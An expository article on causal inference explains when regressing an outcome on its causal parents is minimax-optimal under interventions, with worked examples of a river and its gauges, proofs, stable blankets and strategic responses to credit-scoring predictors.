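# When predicting from causal parents is worst-case optimal under interventions

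## What do "causal parents", "intervention" and "worst case" mean here?

In statistics and machine learning, a predictor is a rule that estimates an outcome $Y$ from other measured quantities, the covariates $X$. Analysts usually fit the rule to past data and keep the version with the smallest average error on that data. Such a rule uses anything that correlates with the outcome, whether it is a cause of $Y$, an effect of $Y$, or something that only shares a cause with $Y$. This is harmless and even desirable as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If conditions change between fitting and use, some of the correlations change too, and the rule can predict poorly.

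*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer who estimates the chance that a customer will file a claim. The insurer knows the car's colour and how many safety features it has. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who installs more safety features lowers both the estimate and the true chance of a claim. A customer who picks a different colour may lower the estimate without changing the true chance.

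One remedy is to predict the outcome only from its direct causes. The intuitive argument for this, given by Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, is that we expect a causal mechanism to be a property of the physical world that does not depend on what we feed into it. The mathematical argument is that, under suitable conditions, this predictor has the smallest possible error in the worst situation that the changes can produce. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a direct cause, a change and a worst situation.

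### Causal parents

A structural causal model is a set of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The running example has three variables:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + e_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + e_2,$$

where $N_1$, $e_Y$ and $e_2$ are independent noises with mean 0 and variance 1. To have something to picture, let $X_1$ be yesterday's rainfall in a valley, $Y$ today's river level and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge in the river, each as a deviation from its average in convenient units. The sign := marks a direction. Rain raises the river and the river moves the gauge. Nobody makes it rain by pushing the gauge up, although ordinary algebra would happily let one solve these equations for $X_1$.

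The causal parents of $Y$ are the variables that appear in its assignment, so here $X_1$ is the only one. The children of $Y$ are the variables whose assignments contain $Y$, here $X_2$. The descendants of $Y$ are its children, their children and so on. The graph of the model has an arrow from each parent to each of its children, here $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, and the theory mostly assumes that this graph has no loops. Whether a variable is a parent of $Y$ depends on which other variables the model includes. If a hydrologist adds soil moisture between rain and river, rain may stop being a parent of $Y$ and become a more distant ancestor.

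The causal function and the parent regression are easy to confuse. If the assignment of the outcome has the form $Y := f(X) + \text{noise}$, then $f$ is the causal function. The parent regression is the average of $Y$ given its observed parents, as estimated from training data. In the running example, both are $x_1$. They differ under hidden confounding, where an unobserved variable affects both the covariates and $Y$. For example, a warm spell could bring rain and also melt snow upstream. Rainy days would then have higher water partly because of the snowmelt, so the regression would overstate the effect of rain.

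### Interventions and environments

An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves all the others unchanged. The gauge offers an example of each common kind:

- A hard intervention, or do-intervention, fixes the variable at a value. The gauge jams, and $X_2 := 3$.
- A soft intervention alters the assignment without cutting the variable off from its causes. The gauge wears out and its noise doubles, so $X_2 := Y + 2e_2$.
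- A shift intervention adds a quantity $s$, constant or random, and otherwise leaves the assignment as it was. Someone mounts the gauge at the wrong height, and $X_2 := Y + e_2 + s$.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) defines all of these for linear models and treats shifts as soft interventions. Kühne and colleagues also allow the new assignment to use variables that the old one did not, for example when an operator starts correcting the gauge according to the rainfall.

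Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. A gauge reading of 3 is normally good evidence that the river is high. But if the gauge has jammed at 3, the reading is not evidence of the river's level, because the assignment that connected the gauge to the river is gone.

An environment is a setting in which data arise, with its own joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries and of consecutive blocks of time in an economic series. The training environments are those that supply data. The predictor has to work in unobserved test environments, such as the rest of the world's countries or next year.

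The theory treats the difference between two environments as an intervention, whether or not anybody intervened on purpose. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) say in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that they use the structural causal model as a technical device. The model has to reproduce the training distribution, and its interventions have to produce the right test distributions. Their results hold even if the model's other implications about causes and effects are wrong.

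### Risk and the worst case

The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a given distribution. The loss is squared error unless stated otherwise, so a predictor that is always off by 2 has risk 4. On any single distribution, the predictor with the smallest risk is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome among cases with the same covariates.

With many possible test distributions there are many risks, and one has to decide how to combine them. The results at issue here take the largest. Let the intervention class $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of interventions under consideration. The worst-case risk of a predictor is the largest risk it can have over $\mathcal{I}$, and a minimax predictor is one whose worst-case risk is as small as possible. Writing $\hat f$ for a predictor, to keep it apart from the causal function $f$, the problem is

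$$\min_{\hat f} \; \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \; \mathbb{E}_i\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the expectation under intervention $i$. (The supremum stands in for a maximum because, in an infinite class, the risk may creep up to a limit without ever reaching it.) Suppose one predictor of the length of hospital stays has risk 2 in one hospital and 5 in another, while a rival has risk 4 in both. The rival is worse on average, 4 against 3.5, but its worst case is 4 instead of 5, so it is the minimax choice of the two. Christiansen and colleagues point out that in general a minimax predictor need not exist, and need not be unique if it does.

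The solution depends on $\mathcal{I}$, so the claim that causal prediction is worst-case optimal is neither true nor false unless it specifies the class of interventions. If $\mathcal{I}$ contains only the trivial intervention that changes nothing, then, as Christiansen and colleagues note, the conditional mean given all covariates is minimax, and it can use effects of $Y$ as well as causes. If $\mathcal{I}$ also allows arbitrary changes to the assignment of $Y$, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk, so worst-case risk can't distinguish between them. The parent regression is optimal for classes in between. For instance, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that, with some technical restrictions, it is minimax over all distributions that share the training distribution of $Y$ given its parents.

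Naming the class is also an assumption about the future, because training data can show only what has varied so far. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that the relation between $Y$ and the chosen covariates will also hold in the test environment. They call this assumption strong and untestable from training data, but they believe that nobody can prove anything nontrivial about unseen environments without a similar one.

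### Two rival predictors

In the river example, before any intervention, the parent predictor is $\hat Y = X_1$. Its error is $Y - X_1 = e_Y$, so its risk is the variance of $e_Y$, which is 1.

The rival uses both covariates. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $e_Y + e_2$, which is a noisy measurement of exactly the part of $Y$ that rainfall misses. Since $e_Y$ and $e_2$ have equal variance, the best linear guess at $e_Y$ is half of that difference. Adding the guess to the parent predictor gives

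$$\hat Y = X_1 + 0.5\,(X_2 - X_1) = 0.5\,X_1 + 0.5\,X_2.$$

The error is now $0.5\,e_Y - 0.5\,e_2$, with variance $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. If the noises are Gaussian, this predictor is the conditional mean of $Y$ given the two covariates, so no function of them has a lower mean squared error on the training distribution.

| Covariates used | Best linear predictor | Training risk |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
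| $X_1$ (parent) | $X_1$ | 1 |
| $X_2$ (child) | $\tfrac{2}{3}X_2$ | 0.67 |
| both | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | 0.5 |

On the training data, the child alone predicts better than the parent alone, just as a decent gauge is more informative about a river than yesterday's rain. The parent predictor has twice the child predictor's risk there, so the case for it cannot rest on that data. Choosing it means accepting an extra 0.5 of risk now in return for protection against changes that may not come.

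### Invariance

The protection comes from a property called invariance, which means that the distribution of $Y$ given its parents stays the same however the assignments other than that of $Y$ change. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial. This distribution depends only on the function in the assignment of $Y$ and on the distribution of the noise, and neither has changed. Given rainfall $x$, the river level is $x + e_Y$, whatever happens to the weather or to the gauge. But the distribution of $Y$ given the gauge reading can change, because it depends on how well the gauge works.

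Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the same three assignments, except that $N_1$ and $e_Y$ have a variance $\sigma^2$ that differs between environments. The regression on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 at every $\sigma^2$. The regression on both covariates has weights $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. At $\sigma^2 = 1$ that is the half-and-half predictor above, but at $\sigma^2 = 10$ the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. (Strictly, their change reaches the noise of $Y$ too, so only the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays fixed and its spread does not.)

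A set of covariates is invariant if the distribution of $Y$ given those covariates is the same in every environment considered. The parents of $Y$ are invariant if there is no intervention on $Y$ and no hidden confounding, but other sets can be invariant too. For example, if the environments differ only in the gauge, the river behaves the same in all of them, so even the empty set is invariant. Using the empty set means always predicting 0, which has risk 2, so an invariant set does not necessarily give accurate predictions.

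Peters and colleagues warn that indirect causes, or an incomplete set of direct ones, may not be enough for invariance. If rain acts on the river through soil moisture, a prediction from rain alone stops working once somebody drains the soil. An invariant distribution also does not guarantee a constant risk. If river levels were more erratic after heavy rain, a wetter climate would raise the risk of the parent predictor even though the relation between rain and river had not changed. This cannot happen in the running example, because the noise is additive and independent of $X_1$.

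The idea is older than most of this vocabulary. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked how to predict consumption if a government decided to hold national income at a fixed level. Pearl (2014) recounts in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* that Haavelmo changed the equation for income, adding government spending to offset whatever consumers and investors do, and kept the equations for consumption and investment as they were. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed deleting the manipulated variable's equation instead. That deletion became the do-operator of modern causal inference, which Pearl did much to develop.

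Haavelmo called an equation "autonomous", a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch, if it survives changes elsewhere in the system. In his example, driving a car on a flat, dry road can establish very precisely how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, but that relation may fail as soon as any part of the engine changes, while the laws of thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo also treated autonomy as a matter of degree, relative to the range of changes considered, which is an early form of the dependence on the intervention class.

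For about seventy years, researchers inferred invariance from causes. Peters and colleagues did the reverse, using data from several environments to find which sets of covariates are invariant and inferring causes from those sets. The parents are one of the invariant sets, so a covariate that belongs to every invariant set must be a parent. Bühlmann suspects that nobody tried this earlier because invariance is much easier to detect in today's large datasets.

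Invariance makes the parent regression stable. For it to be the best choice in the worst case as well, and for an analyst to be able to use it, four conditions matter:

1. No intervention on the outcome. Nobody builds a dam that changes how the river responds to rain.
2. No hidden confounding. There is no unrecorded warm spell behind both the rain and the high water.
3. Known parents. The analyst knows that rainfall is the cause and the gauge reading the effect, which the correlations alone do not reveal.
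4. Strong enough shifts. The gauge can go wrong by a lot. If it could only ever be off by a hair, throwing its readings away would be a waste.

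## Why is the parent regression optimal under arbitrary interventions?

Suppose all four conditions hold and everything except the mechanism behind the outcome can change by any amount. In the river example, the parent predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ keeps its risk of 1 whatever happens to the rain or the gauge. The regression on both covariates has half that risk before any intervention, but it relies on the gauge, so its risk can rise when the gauge changes.

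### A gauge that can be off by any amount

Someone mounts the gauge too high by $s$, so that $X_2 := Y + e_2 + s$. The error of the two-covariate regression becomes

$$Y - 0.5X_1 - 0.5X_2 = 0.5\,e_Y - 0.5\,e_2 - 0.5\,s,$$

and its risk is $0.5 + 0.25\,s^2$. This passes the parent predictor's risk of 1 at $s^2 = 2$, an offset of about 1.4 standard deviations of the gauge's ordinary noise, and then grows without limit.

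| Offset $s$ | Risk of $X_1$ | Risk of $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | Risk of $\tfrac{2}{3}X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 25.5 | 45.1 |

Changes in the weather don't harm the two-covariate prediction in this way. If a wetter year adds some amount to $X_1$, the river and the gauge rise by the same amount. The prediction does too, because its weights, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to one.

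Would a smaller weight on the gauge help? For a general linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ the risk is

$$(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2 + b^2s^2.$$

Unless $b = 0$, the last term grows without limit as $s$ grows. Setting $b = 0$ leaves $1 + (1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1$. So if $s$ has no limit, $X_1$ is the only minimax predictor among the linear ones. If $s$ has a known limit, putting some weight on the gauge lowers the worst-case error.

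No predictor, linear or nonlinear, has a worst-case risk below 1 here. A nonlinear rule could use the gauge when its reading is plausible given the rain and ignore it otherwise, so that a wild reading does no harm. But such a rule does worse than the parent predictor at moderate offsets, where the gauge is wrong but still plausible. To prove the bound, take all noises to be Gaussian and let the offset be random, Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$, and independent of everything else. The lowest risk that any function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ can then achieve is $1 - 1/(2+v)$, which is 0.5 for $v = 0$, 0.9 for $v = 8$ and 0.99 for $v = 98$. The risk under a random offset is an average of risks under constant offsets, so every predictor's worst-case risk over constant offsets is at least $1 - 1/(2+v)$ for every $v$, and therefore at least 1. Kühne and colleagues prove a general result of this type,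 in which interventions need to make the gauge useless only in the limit.

### The theorem

The general theorem, by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, replaces the rain by an arbitrary invariant set $S$. The parents are such a set under the conditions above, though not always the only one. Let $N$ be the set of remaining covariates and let

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$$

be the regression on $S$ in the training data. If $S$ is the set of parents, $f_S$ is the parent regression. The worst case runs over a class $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ that meets two requirements:

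- $Y$ given $X_S$ has the same distribution as in training.
- The distribution has a density with respect to one fixed product measure $\mu$.

The first requirement allows the parents to have any distribution and the other covariates to relate to the parents and to $Y$ in any way. For example, the gauge may run backwards, repeat last week's level, produce random numbers or become perfect. The second requirement is technical. For continuous variables $\mu$ is usually ordinary volume, and for discrete ones it counts points. The proof uses the fact that $\mu$ is a *product* measure, which means, roughly, that no combination of individually possible values is ruled out.

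The nonlinear version, Theorem 4 in their appendix, is then

$$f_S \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{f \text{ continuous}} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

Theorem 1, in the main text, is the linear version. It assumes that $Y$ is a linear function of $X_S$ plus noise, where the noise is independent of $X_S$ and has the same distribution in every environment. The minimum is over linear predictors of all the covariates, and the solution has the regression coefficients on $S$ and zeros elsewhere. The linearity assumption matters because only linear predictors are considered. If the river responded to the square of the rainfall, the best straight line would have a different slope in a dry climate than in a wet one, and there would be no reason to expect the line fitted to the training data to be worst-case optimal.

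Kühne and colleagues extend the nonlinear version to all measurable predictors, including discontinuous ones, and to binary outcomes. They also allow any loss for which the mean is the unique best single guess, such as the log loss for a binary outcome, and they assume that the worst-case risk of $f_S$ is finite.

### The proof

The proof pairs every test distribution with a second one in which the covariates outside $S$ are useless.

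**Step 1: build the second distribution.** Take any distribution $Q$ in $\mathcal{P}$, with density $q$, and define $P$ by the density

$$p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y)\; q(x_N).$$

In the river example, we can take a long record of daily rain, river level and gauge readings, and shuffle the gauge column. Each day keeps its own rain and river level but gets another day's gauge reading. The overall distribution of gauge readings is unchanged, but the readings are now independent of rain and river level.

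**Step 2: check that it belongs to the class.** The pair $(X_S, Y)$ has the same distribution under $P$ as under $Q$, so the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is unchanged. The density exists because $\mu$ is a product measure. If $\mathcal{P}$ instead allowed only gauge readings within 1 of the true level, shuffling would produce forbidden combinations and the proof would fail at this step.

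**Step 3: no predictor beats $f_S$ under $P$.** Let $f$ be any predictor and hold $x_N$ at some value. What remains of $f$ is a function of $x_S$ alone. Because $X_N$ is independent of $(X_S, Y)$, holding it fixed leaves the distribution of $(X_S, Y)$ as it was, and among functions of $x_S$ alone the conditional mean $f_S$ has the lowest risk. This is true for every value of $x_N$, so it is true on average:

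$$R_P(f) \ge R_P(f_S),$$

where $R_P$ is the risk under $P$.

**Step 4.** The error of $f_S$ depends only on $X_S$ and $Y$, whose joint distribution is the same under $P$ and $Q$, so $f_S$ has the same risk under both, $R_P(f_S) = R_Q(f_S)$.

**Step 5: put the pieces together.** For every $Q$ in the class,

$$\sup_{P' \in \mathcal{P}} R_{P'}(f) \;\ge\; R_P(f) \;\ge\; R_P(f_S) \;=\; R_Q(f_S).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $Q$. Taking the supremum over $Q$ on the right shows that the worst-case risk of $f$ is at least that of $f_S$. ∎

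In the running example, shuffling the gauge column of the training data turns $X_2$ into an independent variable with variance 3. The error of the two-covariate regression becomes $0.5X_1 + e_Y - 0.5X_2$, so its risk rises from 0.5 to $0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2$, which is no better than always predicting 0. The parent predictor has risk 1 both before and after the shuffle.

A decomposition of the risk, which Christiansen and colleagues use for the causal function, shows where the advantage went:

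$$R(f) = R(f_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_S)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f_S)(f - f_S)\big].$$

Any departure from $f_S$ adds its own mean square to the risk, which is the middle term. The last term lowers the risk only if the departure correlates positively with the error of $f_S$. For the two-covariate regression on the training data, the middle term adds 0.5 and the last term subtracts 1, so the risk is $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. On the shuffled data, the middle term adds 1 and the last term is zero.

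There is more than one way to make a covariate useless. The proof in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) uses an environment in which every covariate other than the causal parents is constant, so that it cannot carry information about $Y$. A gauge that has jammed at $c$ gives the two-covariate regression a risk of $1.25 + 0.25\,c^2$, which exceeds 1 even if the gauge happens to jam at its usual average of 0. (A constant has no density with respect to ordinary volume, so a jammed gauge falls outside $\mathcal{P}$ on that choice of $\mu$, although it is a perfectly ordinary intervention.)

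### Which interventions the proof needs

Interventions that leave $Y$ alone preserve its distribution given its parents, so, technicalities about densities aside, they produce only distributions in $\mathcal{P}$, the class the theorem covers. They may not produce all of $\mathcal{P}$, though, and a predictor that is minimax over a class need not be minimax over part of it. For example, if the gauge can be off by at most 1, every resulting distribution lies in $\mathcal{P}$, yet the two-covariate regression has a worst-case risk of 0.75, lower than the parent predictor's.

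Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) state the missing requirement in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* For every environment in the class, the proof needs another one in which the remaining covariates are independent of both the outcome and the invariant set. They also show that a weaker requirement, which they call the controllability condition, is enough. Under this condition, the full set of covariates in the modified environment is no more informative about $Y$ than the invariant features alone. Step 3 still holds because the best predictor in that environment is again $f_S$. Step 4 also requires that the modification leave the risk of $f_S$ unchanged.

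Their example is a classifier that identifies the animal in a photograph. A dog is photographed on grass, then in front of a green screen in a studio that recreates the same wind and light. The dog looks the same, but the background no longer helps identify it. A classifier that uses only the animal's appearance can be optimal if the possible test cases include studio pictures like this. But if all test pictures show animals in their natural habitat, the background always helps, so the classifier should use it too.

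In a structural causal model, being able to randomise the children of $Y$ is enough to make the parent regression worst-case optimal. Replacing each child's assignment with independent noise leaves $Y$ with no descendants. Without hidden confounding, every covariate that is not a descendant of $Y$ is independent of $Y$ given the parents, so the parents then carry all the information the covariates contain about $Y$. The parents keep their distribution because, in an acyclic graph, no descendant of $Y$ can affect them. The parent regression is therefore minimax for any intervention class that contains, along with each intervention, the same intervention combined with randomised children. A theorem of Kühne and colleagues covers this case and the case where some children cannot be intervened on, for which the optimal predictor changes.

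So the theorem doesn't require arbitrary interventions on every covariate, only that interventions can remove, at least in the limit, any information the effects of $Y$ carry about $Y$.

### Noise that depends on the parents

The proof never assumes that the noise in $Y$ has the same variance everywhere. Change the river example so that $e_Y$ has variance 1 on ordinary days and variance 4 after heavy rain, say when $|x_1| > 2$. The risk of the parent predictor is now

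$$1 + 3\cdot\Pr(\text{heavy rain}),$$

which depends on the climate. Its worst case is 4, in a place where it rains heavily every day.

The parent predictor is still minimax, because the proof compares each distribution with its own shuffled copy, which has the same climate. A single shuffled copy for all distributions would not be enough. A shuffled record from a very dry place only proves that no predictor has a worst-case risk much below 1, which is a weak bound if the parent predictor's worst case is 4. With constant noise, the parent predictor has the same risk everywhere, so one copy is enough. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for additive noise, where the causal function is minimax if the class contains at least one intervention that makes the covariates independent of the noise in $Y$.

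Uneven noise also explains why the minimax predictor need not be unique. Only the largest risk counts, so a predictor's risk can rise somewhat where it is lower without changing the worst case. In the rain example, consider a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone after heavy rain. On ordinary days it adds the usual gauge correction $0.5(X_2 - X_1)$, limited to at most 0.5 in either direction. Whatever happens to the gauge, the predictor's root mean squared error on ordinary days is at most $1 + 0.5$, so its risk there is at most 2.25. The worst case is still heavy rain every day, with risk 4, so this predictor is also minimax. It is more accurate than the parent predictor as long as the gauge works and the noises are Gaussian.

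There are also bad minimax predictors. Adding 1 to every ordinary-day forecast raises the risk on those days from 1 to 2. The resulting predictor is worse than the parent predictor in any climate with ordinary days, but its worst-case risk is still 4.

With constant noise there is no such slack, because the parent predictor already has the maximum risk of 1 in every shuffled copy, and any departure from it adds its mean square to that risk. In the original river example, the parent predictor is therefore the only minimax predictor over $\mathcal{P}$, apart from changes at covariate values that have probability zero. If instead the noise variance grew without bound as the rain got heavier, and there were no limit on how heavy the rain could be, every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk, so they would all tie.

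### Bühlmann's version

Bühlmann describes the class by what the environments do instead of by the distributions they produce. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all environments $e$ that satisfy two conditions:

1. $e$ does not act directly on $Y$.
2. $e$ does not change the mechanism between $X$ and $Y$.

For a linear model the claim is then

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{b}\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big] = \text{causal parameter},$$

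where $Y^e$ and $X^e$ are the outcome and the covariates in environment $e$. The causal parameter is the vector of coefficients in the assignment of $Y$, with zeros for the covariates that are not parents. In the river example it is $(1, 0)$.

Bühlmann first describes the two conditions loosely and then makes them precise. The assignment of $Y$ stays the same in every environment, and its noise keeps its distribution and stays independent of the parents. No other variable needs an assignment, so the covariates may arise in any manner, provided that they have finite second moments and none is an exact linear combination of the others. This requires modest causal knowledge, since the analyst has to be right about just one equation. Hidden variables may act on the covariates as long as they do not also affect $Y$.

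The proposition that accompanies this precise form shows that the parents are invariant. Deriving the equation from this invariance requires the shuffling argument or something like it. $\mathcal{F}$ is large enough for that argument because an environment with a shuffled gauge satisfies both conditions. With constant noise, the equals sign is also justified, because any other coefficient vector has strictly higher risk in the shuffled environment, so the minimiser is unique.

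Bühlmann adds that the environments should ideally change the distribution of $X$, because such changes help to identify causal effects from data. The equation also depends on such changes, because if $\mathcal{F}$ contained only the training environment, the solution in the river example would be $(0.5, 0.5)$.

A causal parameter is usually defined by what would happen under an intervention. Bühlmann finds the equation attractive because it also characterises the parameter as the solution of an optimisation problem about prediction error. This suggests looking for causal structure by minimising a suitable worst-case risk, which may avoid some of the difficulties of searching for a graph.

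### What the theorem does not promise

The parent predictor need not be the best one in any environment that the analyst will actually meet. Suppose the gauge is off by a known amount $s$. Subtracting $s$ from the reading and then using both covariates gives risk 0.5, for every $s$. So each of these environments has a predictor with half the risk of $X_1$, but it is a different predictor each time, and to choose it one has to know the offset. The best that a single predictor can guarantee over all offsets is 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues draw the same contrast: the optimal predictor for the test environment is not available at training time, whereas one can estimate theirs from the training data. (Whether it also does well on average over environments is a separate matter.)

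The guaranteed risk need not be small either. It is the largest possible average variance of $Y$ given its parents, and the parents may explain very little. Suppose $e_Y$ has variance 99 instead of 1, as in a river that depends mostly on things other than yesterday's rain. The parent predictor is still minimax, with a risk of 99, but a constant forecast has a risk of only 100 on the training data, and the regression on both covariates has a training risk of 0.99. A constant offset in the gauge would have to exceed 10 standard deviations of its noise before the parent predictor had the lower risk. The theorem still applies if offsets that large are possible, but if they are not, using the parent predictor means accepting a hundredfold increase in risk to protect against something that will not happen.

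The theorem holds for every invariant set $S$, not only the parents, but the class $\mathcal{P}$ changes with $S$. In the river example, if only the gauge varies between environments, the empty set is invariant too. Always forecasting 0 is then minimax, with risk 2, over all distributions in which the river level keeps its overall distribution. That class includes worlds in which rain no longer affects the river, but excludes a wetter climate that raises the river. The parent predictor is minimax, with risk 1, over a different class. The two results are consistent, but neither determines which set to use. Kühne and colleagues object to the theorem on these grounds, and also because $\mathcal{P}$ may contain shifts that no available intervention can produce. They fix the set of possible interventions and ask which predictor is best. That predictor can use effects of $Y$ that nobody can tamper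 with.

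## What if only some covariates can be intervened on?

The parent regression is worst-case optimal if interventions can destroy whatever information the other covariates carry about $Y$. Some covariates may be out of reach, though. Suppose the river has a second gauge, which the water authority has sealed in concrete so that nobody can move it:

$$X_3 := Y + e_3,$$

where $e_3$ is another independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The old gauge $X_2$ can still be off by any amount $s$.

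The sealed gauge is an effect of the river level, not a cause, but nothing can change its assignment. The predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_3$ has risk 0.5, by the same calculation as for the old gauge. It keeps this risk at every offset because it does not use $X_2$. The regression on all three covariates weights each by one third and has risk $1/3 + s^2/9$.

| Offset $s$ of the old gauge | Risk of $X_1$ | Risk of $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_3$ | Risk of $\tfrac13(X_1 + X_2 + X_3)$ |
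|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |

The parent predictor is no longer minimax. Leaving out the sealed gauge because it is not a cause doubles the risk and protects only against interventions on the gauge, which cannot happen.

### Building the stable blanket

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, introduced the set that takes the place of the parents here, and called it the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues illustrate it on a graph with five covariates. They leave the variables abstract, but a river below a reservoir fits them. (The numbering is theirs, so $X_2$ is not the old gauge here.)

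- $X_2$ is the rainfall. It affects $X_1$, the amount of water that the reservoir releases, and both affect the river level $Y$.
- $X_3$ is a sealed gauge, which depends only on $Y$.
- $X_4$ is an open gauge, which depends on $Y$ and also on $X_2$, because rain gets into it.
- $X_5$ is a website that displays the open gauge's reading, with some error.

People can intervene on the release $X_1$ and on the open gauge $X_4$, but on nothing else. The stable blanket then takes five steps:

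1. Start with the parents of $Y$, which are $X_1$ and $X_2$. It doesn't matter that someone can change the release, because the river responds to a given release as it did before.
2. List the children of $Y$, which are $X_3$ and $X_4$.
3. Strike out every child that someone can intervene on, along with everything downstream of it. This removes $X_4$ and $X_5$. Nobody tampers with the website, but any error in the open gauge ends up there too. Kühne and colleagues call these variables forbidden descendants.
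4. Add the children that remain, here $X_3$.
5. Add the other parents of those children. $X_3$ has none.

The result is $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$.

Step 5 includes the other parents of a child because they can help predict $Y$ even if they have nothing to do with $Y$ themselves. For example, suppose the sealed gauge drifts with the temperature $T$, so that $X_3 := Y + T + e_3$. The temperature alone carries no information about the river, but we need it to correct the gauge. Leaving it out would also make the prediction unstable, because the gauge would read too high in a warmer year.

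Without step 3, the same recipe gives the Markov blanket, here $\{X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4\}$. This is the smallest set of covariates that contains all the information the covariates have about $Y$. The website is not in it because it adds no information once the open gauge is known. As long as nothing changes, no predictor has a lower risk than the regression on the Markov blanket.

The stable blanket always contains the parents and is always a subset of the Markov blanket. Pfister and colleagues note that it equals the Markov blanket if there are no interventions, and contains only the parents if interventions act on every covariate. In the original river example, the only child is a gauge that can go wrong, so the stable blanket is $\{X_1\}$.

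The recipe requires a known graph without loops or hidden variables. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, extends the idea to graphs that have them and finds that some of these graphs have no suitable set.

### At least as good as the parents in every environment

Pfister and colleagues proved that the stable blanket has the smallest average risk among invariant sets. Lemma 2 of Kühne and colleagues is stronger. Write $f_{SB}$ for the regression of $Y$ on the stable blanket, $f_{PA}$ for the parent regression and $R_e$ for the risk in environment $e$. Then no predictor that avoids the forbidden descendants has a lower risk than $f_{SB}$ in any environment. In particular,

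$$R_e(f_{SB}) \le R_e(f_{PA}) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all covariates except the forbidden descendants is the same in every environment. Among these covariates, those outside the stable blanket add no information about $Y$ once the blanket is known. So $f_{SB}$ is the conditional mean of $Y$ given all of these covariates in every environment, and no function of them can have a lower risk.

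Unlike the minimax theorems, this result doesn't rely on strong interventions or a worst case. If the graph is right, the parent regression doesn't predict better in any environment. The parents can still be preferable, for example because they are cheaper to measure or because the analyst is unsure whether the gauge is really sealed.

### When people react to the predictor

Interventions are sometimes a response to the predictor itself. Kühne and colleagues model this as a prediction-intervention game. A leader publishes a predictor, and a follower looks at it and then chooses an intervention to suit the follower's own objective. The leader's problem is

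$$\min_{\hat f} \; \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}^*(\hat f)} R_e(\hat f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}^*(\hat f)$ contains the environments that are best for the follower once $\hat f$ is public. The follower can also stand for a whole population of people who each respond to their own circumstances.

One of their examples is consumer credit in the United States. Credit scores have traditionally counted "authorized-user accounts", usually credit cards that the applicant may use without being liable for the debt. For a fee, some companies add an applicant to a stranger's old, well-kept account. This raises the applicant's score without making them more likely to repay a loan. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit category. The scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts, but settled for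 giving them less weight after warnings that ignoring them might violate a rule that protects spouses.

Is the stable blanket still better than the parents in such a game? Lemma 2 doesn't settle this, because the follower may choose one environment in response to $f_{SB}$ and another in response to $f_{PA}$. Theorem 3 shows that the leader's risk with $f_{SB}$ is at most that with $f_{PA}$ for two kinds of follower:

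- An adversary, who wants the leader's risk to be as high as possible. Since $f_{SB}$ has no higher risk in any environment, its highest risk is no higher either.
- Someone who wants a high (or low) average prediction and pays a cost for changing the covariates, like the credit applicants. Both predictors are conditional means given invariant sets, so in each environment the average prediction of both equals the average of $Y$. The follower is therefore indifferent between the two predictors and chooses the same environments for both, and in those $f_{SB}$ is at least as good.

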